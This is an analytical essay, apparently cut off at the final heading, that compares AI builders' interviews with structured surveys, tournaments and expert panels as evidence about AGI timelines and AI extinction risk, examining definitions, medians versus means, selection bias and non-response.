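# Interviews with AI builders versus structured elicitation as evidence about AI risk

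## The conflicting estimates and the four ways of asking

Estimates of when AI will match human abilities, and of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, come mostly from two kinds of source. The first is interviews and online posts by AI builders, the people who develop advanced AI systems or lead companies that do. The second is structured elicitation, in which researchers put set questions to a defined group of respondents and combine the answers in a stated way. Neither uses a proven technique. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that for such judgments "there are no established methods of making them well", and they offer their own survey as one piece of evidence among several.

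The estimates are far apart. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend) at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with several rival definitions.

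The research group AI Impacts ran the structured survey that Grace and colleagues describe, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the other three structured exercises. The first was a 2022 tournament, whose AI results Rose Hadshar wrote up with the institute. The second was a 2023 project that paired people worried about AI with people who were not. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The third is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its spring 2026 answers. Some participants were domain experts, included for their knowledge of the subject, and others were superforecasters, included for their record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run political and economic questions.

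| Source | Date | Who answered | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in Nolan | September 2026 | One AI builder | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Above 10% |
| Legg, in Digg | November 2026 | One AI builder | "Minimal AGI": an artificial agent can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | Before 2028 | 65% |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Open | 50% chance by 2047 |
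| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 2,704 AI researchers | HLMI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming HLMI exists | None | Median 5% |
| Hadshar | June to October 2022 | 29 domain experts on AI | AI extinction: AI reduces the human population below 5,000 | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Hadshar | June to October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI extinction, as above | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
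| Rosenberg and colleagues | April to May 2023 | 11 concerned domain experts | AI causes extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years | By 2100 | Median 20% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | April to May 2023 | 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters | Extinction or collapse, as above | By 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | AI experts on the LEAP panel | More than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Before 2100, assuming it happens by then | Median year 2050 |

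### How much of the gap is disagreement

Much of the apparent gap of more than twenty years between Legg and the LEAP experts comes from their definitions. Legg's minimal AGI only has to do the mental tasks that most people can do. The LEAP question requires a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. HLMI is harder still, because "every task" includes physical work. Someone could expect minimal AGI in 2027 and HLMI in 2047 without contradicting themselves.

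Different definitions of AGI don't fully explain the gap, because two DeepMind founders and the LEAP panel also disagree about timing. In an earlier interview, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after the minimal kind, which points to the early 2030s. He defines full AGI as spanning all of human cognition, including the invention of new scientific theories. The median LEAP expert gives only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. Legg's fellow founder Demis Hassabis, who also means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

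The age of an estimate also matters. The HLMI date of 2047 comes from a 2023 survey, and a similar survey one year earlier gave 2060, so the estimate may well have changed again since.

The gap between the estimates of harm widens when their events and periods are matched. Hubinger's estimate is for everyone dying by 2036, while the tournament asked about all but 5,000 people dying by 2100. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must therefore give at least 10% on the tournament question. The tournament also asked about 2050, which is closer to Hubinger's deadline, and for that year the median was 1.1% among domain experts and 0.03% among superforecasters. Hubinger's figure is at least nine times the experts' median and more than 300 times the superforecasters'. Four years of AI progress separate the two sets of answers and may explain some of the difference. As GDN Online noted, Hubinger called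 the risk from present models "low" and did not spell out how later ones could wipe people out.

A loose comparison can just as easily make different estimates seem to agree. Nolan called Hubinger's figure close to a 10% median from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, but that survey question had no deadline and counted permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity along with extinction. The tournament's domain experts would also seem to agree with Hubinger if one quoted their 12% for AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Nearly the same people gave 3% for extinction.

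In the most striking case, Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups gave probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100 that differed by a factor of more than 150. But when the groups were asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%.

### The four methods

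An interview compilation starts with a list of people and a list of topics. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer covers the topics but can ask follow-up questions, and participants answer in their own words. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers, interviewed the 25 who agreed, and tagged the ideas that recurred in the transcripts. This method produces reasons and counts, but no probabilities. For example, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Journalists assemble looser compilations from public statements like Hubinger's and Legg's, in which the speaker chooses the event, the deadline and how precise to be.

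A researcher survey reaches far more people but gets less from each. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Each completed a questionnaire alone, entering probabilities or years or ticking boxes, and the organisers reduced the answers to a few summary figures. Some surveys collect attitudes instead of forecasts. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on one in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result doesn't show how likely they think a disaster is.

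In a forecasting tournament or panel, superforecasters and domain experts answer the same questions and write down their reasons. The 169 participants in the 2022 tournament also argued in teams and revised their forecasts. LEAP repeatedly surveys a standing panel with new questions, and its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Both formats produce a median forecast for each group and a large body of written argument.

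An adversarial collaboration asks people who already disagree to work out why. The 22 participants in the 2023 project read background material, made forecasts and debated online and on video calls for eight weeks. They were looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The project ranked those cruxes and recorded each side's probability before and after. The concerned group's probability fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

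### Medians, means and conditions

Most of the figures in the table are medians. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5%, but the one high answer raises the mean to 19.6%. Real answers about extinction show a similar gap. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, and a writer can quote either figure as what AI researchers think.

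The same thing happens with dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that was posted in 2025 but is much older, asked respondents to choose a year between 2012 and 5000 or tick "never". In one group, the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2048 and the mean was 2092. The mean was later because a few respondents chose years centuries away, and nobody could choose a year early enough to offset them.

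Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The survey's date of 2047 is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, not a median or mean of individual dates.

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing on the assumption that another happens. An unconditional probability makes no such assumption. Multiplication connects them:

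P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A, given B)

The LEAP figure of 2050 shows why this matters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is the halfway year *given* that this happens. For a person who held both views, the plain chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The year at which that person reaches even odds would fall later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The two medians may come from different panelists, so this is an illustration and no one's actual forecast.)

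Conditional questions also help show why forecasters disagree about extinction. In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with the 0.225% the same people had given for AI extinction without that assumption. The domain experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' low estimates therefore seem to have come partly from doubt that AGI would arrive in time. Most of the gap remained, though, with the experts' median about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. The AI Impacts median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes also assumes HLMI, so it should be compared with these conditional figures rather than with the 3% and 0.38% in the table.

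### Forecasts that someone can score

A forecast question resolves when a known outcome settles it under rules fixed in advance. Some questions resolve quickly. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of software task an AI model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In spring 2026, when the best figure was 1.5 hours, LEAP panelists predicted what the best figure would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

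The deadline for Legg's forecast is the start of 2028, which is soon enough to be useful, but the test for settling it is weak. Legg proposes that a system must pass all the typical human cognitive tasks, and that teams of people must then search for months without finding a weak spot. Two honest judges could easily disagree about whether that had happened.

Forecasts of extinction are much harder to score, partly because of the long wait and partly because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. Survival would also be only weak evidence. Suppose humanity is still here in 2036. A forecaster who gave extinction by then a 10% chance gave survival 90%, while one who gave extinction 0.03% gave survival 99.97%. Survival therefore favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.

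### From private belief to published number

Every estimate in the table began as a private belief, probably a vague one, and several decisions shaped it before publication. The first was whom to ask, and some of those people declined. This selection alone can affect an estimate more than everything else does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a median of about 50% from the audience at a Harvard event, on a question adapted from one that drew 5% from AI researchers. Its authors attribute the difference first to self-selection, though they had also changed the wording and asked more than two years later.

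The respondent then decides how much of the belief to reveal. On resigning from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon said that many executives soften their phrasing in the press and express fear privately (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Respondents could just as easily feel pressure to overstate their fear. Next, the wording of the question forces a loose worry into a particular event, deadline and answer format. In some exercises the respondent also hears opposing arguments and may revise the answer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did not materially move either side.

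The organisers then combine the answers, and someone summarises the result. The summary can introduce an error of its own. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panelists had actually predicted what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded its report after readers objected.

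A builder's public statement involves little of this. Hubinger was not answering a set question, and there were no answers to average. An organiser therefore has fewer chances to distort the number, but the speaker alone chooses the event, the deadline and when to give the estimate.

The last step is to check estimates against what happened, but few are ever checked. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had resolved, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on them. The forecasts for 2100 have not been tested this way.

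## What an interview with an AI builder yields

Field and colleagues describe in detail how they turned long conversations into counts such as "20 of 25". They asked about the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do the work of the people who build AI. Some researchers expect this to lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system builds a better successor more quickly than the one before it did, until the process no longer needs humans.

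### Recruiting and questioning 25 researchers

The team found seven participants through Google Scholar searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" (AI repeatedly improving AI), eight through workshops at two major AI conferences, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. It also asked early participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, a sensible way to reduce the risk of interviewing a single social circle. Still, all three routes lead mainly to people who already think about AI that improves AI, so researchers who consider the idea too silly to write about were unlikely to be invited.

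Fewer than half of the 25 interviewees had ever worked at a frontier company, which the team defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Seven worked at one at the time, and four had left. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the remaining five came from nonprofits, a startup and large technology firms. Because the group was mixed, "20 of 25" can't represent the opinion of AI builders.

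Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a topic guide of 14 questions, which leaves three or four minutes per question. The questions covered how AI might speed up AI research, then what companies would do with such systems, and then risks and remedies. The interviewer defined each technical term when it first came up. The central definition was loose, covering AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. The team chose it to avoid pushing participants towards one picture of the future. But today's coding assistants arguably meet it, so one participant could be talking about a better assistant and another about a company with no human researchers.

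A topic guide can also suggest an answer to participants. The interviewer asked what risks they saw in automated AI research, or whether they saw it amplifying other risks. Amplification was the most common concern, raised in 18 of the 25 transcripts, and one participant called it a "superset worry". Nobody can tell how many would have raised it without the suggestion, though they may well have thought of it on their own.

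Follow-up questions are the main advantage of this format because they can turn a loose expectation into something observable. The interviewer often asked what evidence would change a participant's mind, and 22 transcripts discuss such evidence. Follow-ups made the expectations of a company scientist and a professor more concrete in this way. The scientist noted that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time was doubling about every four months, and guessed that five more doublings would take it to 40 hours of human work. That puts the 40-hour mark around spring 2027, when the guess can be checked. The professor was waiting for a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error.

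The team replaced participants' names with numbers and let them review their quotations before publication. Anonymity probably made some of them franker. One company scientist said that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. But anonymity also prevents readers from comparing a participant's prediction with that person's record, or going back in two years to ask what went wrong. The team promised to delete even the anonymised transcripts when the research ended, so nobody else will be able to reanalyse them.

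*Big Picture AI Safety*, from the research organisation FAR AI, draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts from March 2023 to February 2024 and names many of them. One was David Krueger, who later supervised Field's study. He told FAR AI that AI could plausibly go from leaving the status quo intact to "running amok" in less than a month. His view doesn't discredit the later study, but a reader of that study would want to know it, and couldn't have connected it to him if the interview had been anonymous.

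### From transcripts to counts

Researchers call tagging transcripts with labels "coding". Each count is the number of transcripts that contain a given label, such as "power concentration". Severin Field conducted the interviews, devised most of the labels after reading the transcripts, and was the only person to apply them.

A common check is for a second person to code the same transcripts independently. But simple agreement can be misleading. If two coders each sort 25 transcripts at random into 20 "severe risk" and 5 "not severe", they will still agree on about 17. Agreement on 21 is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Field and colleagues acknowledge that they did no check of this kind.

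The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants into the camps shown in the charts. Claude received one anonymised transcript at a time and chose a category, with an option for unclear cases. The example prompt in the paper also told Claude what kind of organisation the participant worked for. This is a weakness because the charts compare company researchers with academics, and the employer information could have biased how Claude classified ambiguous transcripts. Leaving it out would have avoided the problem for transcripts that didn't reveal the employer themselves.

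One of the study's best-known counts is also uncertain. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. In the results, only 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers. Even counting the mixed answers as internal gives only 16. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, uses only the count based on 20 people, and "half of those with a clear view" is the safer figure to quote.

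Both publications report that 20 of the 25 people interviewed saw automated AI research as a severe risk. Sixteen transcripts also contain doubts about explosive growth, a count that gets less attention, so at least 11 people must be in both groups. The two views are consistent, because someone can doubt that a runaway process will happen and still rank it among the worst things that could. But a headline with only the first number would make the group sound more convinced than it was.

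Retelling a study can have the same effect. In the 2026 article, Field writes that the interviewees do not disagree about whether recursive improvement is possible, although the original paper records two who clearly dismissed it. Field also writes that they "universally" agree that government and the public need to see more of what AI companies are doing, while the paper reports that "almost all" favoured such measures.

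### Why 20 of 25 is not 80% of AI researchers

A count of 20 in a random sample of 25 AI researchers would be evidence about the rest. The standard 95% confidence interval would be wide but informative, from about 61% to 91%. That calculation assumes every researcher had the same chance of taking part, but here the team chose whom to invite.

Of the 182 people Field's team invited, 157 did not take part. The share among those invited would be 11% if all 157 would have disagreed with the 20, and 97% if all would have agreed. The true share is surely between these extremes, but the interviews can't show where. The 182 were also not a cross-section of the field. Field and colleagues accept this and make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

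A second problem with semi-structured interviews is that a topic may never come up, whereas a questionnaire shows whether each person who reached a question answered or skipped it. *Big Picture AI Safety* therefore warns that "N respondents held view X" means *at least* N did. For example, seven of its 17 experts roughly expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up version of today's language models, and four leaned the other way. The other six are unaccounted for, so the number in favour could be anything from seven to 13.

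Even among the seven, two were giving advice about research priorities rather than a forecast. They thought researchers should concentrate on the current kind of AI, however likely it was to reach human level, because it is the only kind they can study now. A tally of predictions hides this difference. For a chart of how many major breakthroughs remain, the interviewer asked only some of the participants and inferred the others' answers from "the vibe of the conversation". FAR AI is unusually candid about this, and other interview studies may contain similar undisclosed guesses.

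### The split between companies and universities

The company researchers in Field's study mostly saw a clear path from current AI to automated AI research. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. All the participants at frontier companies reported regular internal discussions of AI improving itself, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. One PhD student said that people who raise such themes in academia risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

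The division had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while a company scientist expected change to be gradual and easy to observe. With seven people on one side and nine on the other, two or three different participants could have changed the pattern.

According to Field, interviewees offered three explanations for the split: people who believe in the technology go to work at the companies, employees see progress beat expectations at first hand, and the companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Each explanation would produce the same pattern of answers, so we can't tell from the pattern which is right.

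Former employees offer a partial test because they have seen the inside of a company but no longer work for it, though some may still own shares. If first-hand experience fully explained current employees' views, former employees should have similar ones. The four in the study had mixed views on how clear the path was. That counts slightly against the explanation, but people who leave a company may have been less convinced all along, and four people are too few to settle the question.

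### What a questionnaire would have missed

Surveys had shown that researchers' predictions for automating their own work range from years to centuries. To learn why, Owen interviewed eight researchers for the research group Epoch AI and asked what they expected over the following five years (*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, 2024). Two expected AI to take over much of the engineering in their work, two expected only modest help, and four were in between.

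All eight nevertheless agreed on how automation would happen. They expected AI to speed up research mainly by doing the engineering, because researchers spend much more time writing and debugging code than thinking up hypotheses. They disagreed about when AI would be good enough at it. A survey asking for a date would have recorded that disagreement but not the reasoning they shared.

One participant also explained why an AI agent might be impressive and still save little time. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a new method, and the agent reports that it failed. Either the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake, and the researcher may have to repeat the test to find out which. On this account, unreliability does more damage than one would expect from the error rate alone, because the researcher may have to check correct results too.

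Owen also showed participants sample tasks. One was to replace part of a language model with a more efficient version and measure the results. One participant, who had once spent at least a month on similar work, said an AI that could do this would automate 60% of their time. Another, who had a different job, thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

Interviews of this kind are useful for deciding what to measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a direct test at Epoch AI, in which AI agents had to invent a training technique to match one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. That result is better evidence than more opinions would be about whether AI can carry out a research project alone, though it is less informative about how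 much AI speeds up people who work alongside it.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) is based on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, chosen from the interviewers' own contacts. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, for 900 times the mental labour, while the computing power available for experiments grew only at its usual rate. Most interviewees thought that waiting for experiments to run would then be the main limit on progress.

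The interviewers then asked how much faster experiments would go if they never had bugs. Estimates ran from 5% faster to five times faster. The interviewers learned in conversation that "bug" could mean a coding error or something much broader, such as running an experiment and only then realising that its question was misguided. Eliminating the broader kind would speed up experiments far more. A questionnaire would have shown a huge disagreement about how much bugs slow experiments, though some of it may have come from different meanings of "bug".

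The same study is an example of a summary leaving out the most cautious answer. Forethought gives the overall speed-up of AI progress as between two and 20 times, but one researcher had said that three years of progress would take two, a speed-up of only 1.5 times. That researcher's estimates for longer periods were higher, at two to three times, so the summary isn't far off.

FAR AI's interview guide defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental tasks more cheaply than a human. Participants often called this a bad definition, proposed another and answered using that instead. Some took "existential catastrophe" to mean an AI takeover, and others took it to mean permanent damage to society. A survey respondent with the same objections would have had to enter a number anyway. But letting participants choose their own definitions makes their answers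 hard to compare, and the interviewer also reworded the questions as the project went on. Daniel Filan, one of the experts, said that human-level AI was possible within ten years and that it would be "pretty weird" if it were more than a hundred years away. He doubted that numbers would add much to this verbal answer.

Field's participants also gave answers that a list of fixed options would not have included. Asked whether companies would release AI capable of research or keep it to themselves, one said a company could keep its best model and use it to train a cheaper one for sale, a process known as distillation. Another argued that a company would rather use its computing power than rent it out, because $100,000 worth might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. A startup founder replied, in effect, that the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need revenue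 to show investors. Readers can judge these arguments on their merits, even if the participants were unrepresentative.

### Books, podcasts and films

Most people encounter AI builders in interviews made for an audience. Journalists and filmmakers choose guests people will want to hear from, rarely publish a list of who declined, and edit the interviews to keep them interesting. A collection of these interviews is therefore a poor basis for counting how many builders hold a given view, though the selection and editing don't make the answers false.

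Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) came closer to a survey than most interviews do. Ford interviewed 23 prominent researchers and entrepreneurs and asked each for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen answered, and their now outdated estimates averaged 2099. Only the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200, let Ford publish their names with their dates. The other 16 wanted their dates kept anonymous, even though each had a whole chapter of opinions published under their name.

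*The Scaling Era* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with Gavin Leech, collects excerpts from Patel's long interviews with AI researchers and company leaders and arranges them by theme. This format works well for explaining ideas, and Patel's technical follow-up questions draw out reasoning that would be left out of a news story. But two passages on the same page may answer different questions asked years apart, so readers can mistake them for a debate.

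Companies also make or distribute such material. Google DeepMind produces a podcast in which the mathematician Hannah Fry interviews its staff, and it has put *The Thinking Game* (2024), Greg Kohs's documentary about Hassabis and the lab, on its YouTube channel. A company has less reason than an outside interviewer to press a guest on an awkward point and publish an evasive answer, and it has the final say over what its podcast includes.

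### Google DeepMind's two answers

In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind gave two accounts of its progress that seem to conflict. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found no significant speed-up from AI. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

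An interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, came out on November 29. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities.

Something may really have changed in those weeks, since Google released further Gemini 4 models after Argon, but Kavukcuoglu's account makes a sudden change unlikely. He said that the lab had not become good overnight and that it had chosen the right investments six or seven months earlier, which then paid off one by one (Morris, 2026, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an Arabic version of the original Financial Times interview). Six or seven months before late November is April or May, well before the October report. AI agents already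 control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). If so, AI has a substantial role in the lab, but that doesn't show that the role grew between October and November.

Different definitions explain more. The October finding was about the *rate* of progress, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about what *contributed* to it. Suppose a lab's models improve by 10 points in one year without help from AI. The next year, the easy improvements have run out and human effort yields only 7 points, but AI adds 3, so the total is again 10. The lab can truthfully report no speed-up even if its chief truthfully calls AI a major factor.

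Some of the conflict remains, because the company had credited Argon's above-trend score to computing power and investment, while Kavukcuoglu credited the recent jump in capabilities to self-improvement. In a newspaper interview, he could name self-improvement, the earlier investments and Google's in-house chips as sources of strength without saying how much each had contributed. The published versions don't show what question he was answering. "Major factor" is a reporter's paraphrase, and Morris puts only the term "self-improvement" in quotation marks. A chief executive promoting new products also has different incentives from the staff who write a safety report.

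The most likely explanation is therefore a difference in definitions, which the loosely structured interview made larger. The interviewer could have tested this with one follow-up question, asking how much later the new Gemini models would have arrived if AI had not helped to build them.

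## Who is asked and who answers

Only some people go into AI research, a study's organisers invite only some of them, and only some of those invited reply. Each step can change the study's estimates, even if every answer is honest and every question is clear.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of conference authors is the best example of how who is asked differs from who answers, because the team published how many people dropped out at each step and looked up a sample of those who never replied. But no survey of AI researchers can correct for the earlier selection that happened when they chose to work in AI.

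### Who goes into the field

Beliefs about AI affect where researchers work. Those who expect human-level AI within ten years have a strong reason to join a company trying to build it, and those who expect it to be dangerous have a reason to work on making it safe. Researchers who find both ideas far-fetched will probably study something else.

This sorting can produce a large difference of opinion without changing anyone's mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 think a catastrophe is likely. If 20% of those 100 but only 1% of the other 900 go into safety work, the safety field will have 20 worried people and nine unworried ones. A poll of safety researchers would then find 69% worried, compared with 10% of all AI researchers.

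Real groups differ a great deal too. The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and the wider effort to prevent human extinction. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The closest AI Impacts question asked about the next 100 years, and the conference authors' median was 5%, the same as the lowest of the 59 summit answers.

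The comparison isn't perfect, partly because the summit question covered every cause of extinction, while AI Impacts asked only about AI. The summit group also expected AGI early (their median date for even odds was 2033), but they defined it as AI that could fully automate just over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The conference authors expected HLMI by 2047, but HLMI has to do every task, and they answered more than two years earlier. These differences probably explain only part of the fivefold gap in the estimates of harm. The summit organisers also warn that their group leans towards people who had already decided that such risks deserve dedicated work.

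The attendees may still be right. A person may study the arguments carefully, become worried, and take a job in safety as a result. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. They point out that extra thought presumably improves a prediction. But worried people also think about the subject more, and the survey data can't separate the two explanations.

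Selection does make agreement weaker evidence. If most people at a meeting had to take extinction seriously before choosing the career that got them invited, their agreement that the risk is serious adds little to the arguments that persuaded them. Their disagreements may be more informative, and even in this group answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Selection more clearly biases AI builders' views towards early AGI dates than towards high estimates of danger. Expecting AGI soon makes a frontier company more attractive, but fear of AGI could lead some people to join such a company to try to make its systems safe and others to stay away. A bias towards early dates would fit the interviews by Field's team, in which company researchers saw a clearer path to automated AI research than academics did.

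Conference authors are also self-selected. Few people are likely to spend years on AI if they expect it to achieve little, and those who expect it to kill everyone may refuse to work on it. Among the 2023 respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones.

### Who gets an invitation

To define its survey population, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five major AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of those addresses failed, leaving 18,459 people who could have received the invitation.

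Choosing respondents by publication venue is much better than asking around, because anyone can check the list of venues and the organisers can't favour people they agree with. It also means that an "AI researcher" is anyone who has published at those venues. A student with one paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory, and the typical respondent had worked in their area for only five years. Engineers who train frontier models and chief executives are excluded if they don't publish. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what AI builders think, even though some of them were on the mailing list.

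Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list also leaves out the leading conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might well give different answers. AI Impacts had expanded the list from two conferences in 2022 to six venues in 2023. In the 2023 survey, the expected dates for HLMI differed by only about three months between authors from the original two conferences and authors from the added venues. But all six venues are mainly technical, so this comparison provides little evidence about how ethics researchers would answer.

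### Who replies

The invitation to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes, and it sent at least four reminders. It had first tested the payment by offering it to one random group of 1,003 people and offering nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts decided to pay everyone. Payment also helps by attracting people with no particular interest in the subject.

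At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%, and 95% of them reached the end of the survey. That rate is respectable for such a long mailing list, since Grace and colleagues cite an analysis in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. A larger sample isn't necessarily better. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, but AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4%.

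### What the missing 85% could change

AI Impacts asked respondents how likely it was that the long-run impact of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 58% of them gave at least 5%. The median is 5% or more as long as at least half of the group gives 5% or more. To find out how much the non-respondents could matter, let *x* be the share of them who would have done so, and set the share among all the authors to exactly half:

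0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × *x* = 50%

If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have answered 5% or more, the median for the whole population is below 5%.

Respondents and non-respondents would therefore have to differ by only nine percentage points. Without any assumption about the non-respondents, the share among all authors could be anything from 9%, if no non-respondents would have given 5% or more, to 94%, if all of them would have.

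Non-response could plausibly move the median, but it would have to be extreme before one could say that only a fringe of AI researchers took extinction seriously in 2023. If non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give at least 5%, a third of all the authors would still do so.

### Comparing the people who replied with those who didn't

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people working in industry were about three-fifths as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average author, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

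Such differences matter only if the groups also hold different opinions. Industry and academic respondents had the same median of 5%. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe, so more replies from Asia would probably have raised the overall estimate. Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, but only about one author in ten was a woman. Even if no woman had given 5% or more, correcting for the missing women would lower the share of respondents who did from 58% to only about 56%.

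The results by seniority are a little less reassuring. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave 5% or more, well above the 49% threshold. But the share falls with time in the field, from 54% among people with at least five years to 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least 20, which is just under the threshold. Nearly all the non-respondents would have to answer like the group with at least 20 years to pull the median below 5%, though, and it's very unlikely that most non-respondents had been in the field that long.

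Comparing public profiles cannot show whether people's views on AI risk affected their decision to answer the survey. Two professors of the same age, sex, country and citation count may disagree about whether it is worth answering because they think differently about AI risk.

### Refusing because of the questions

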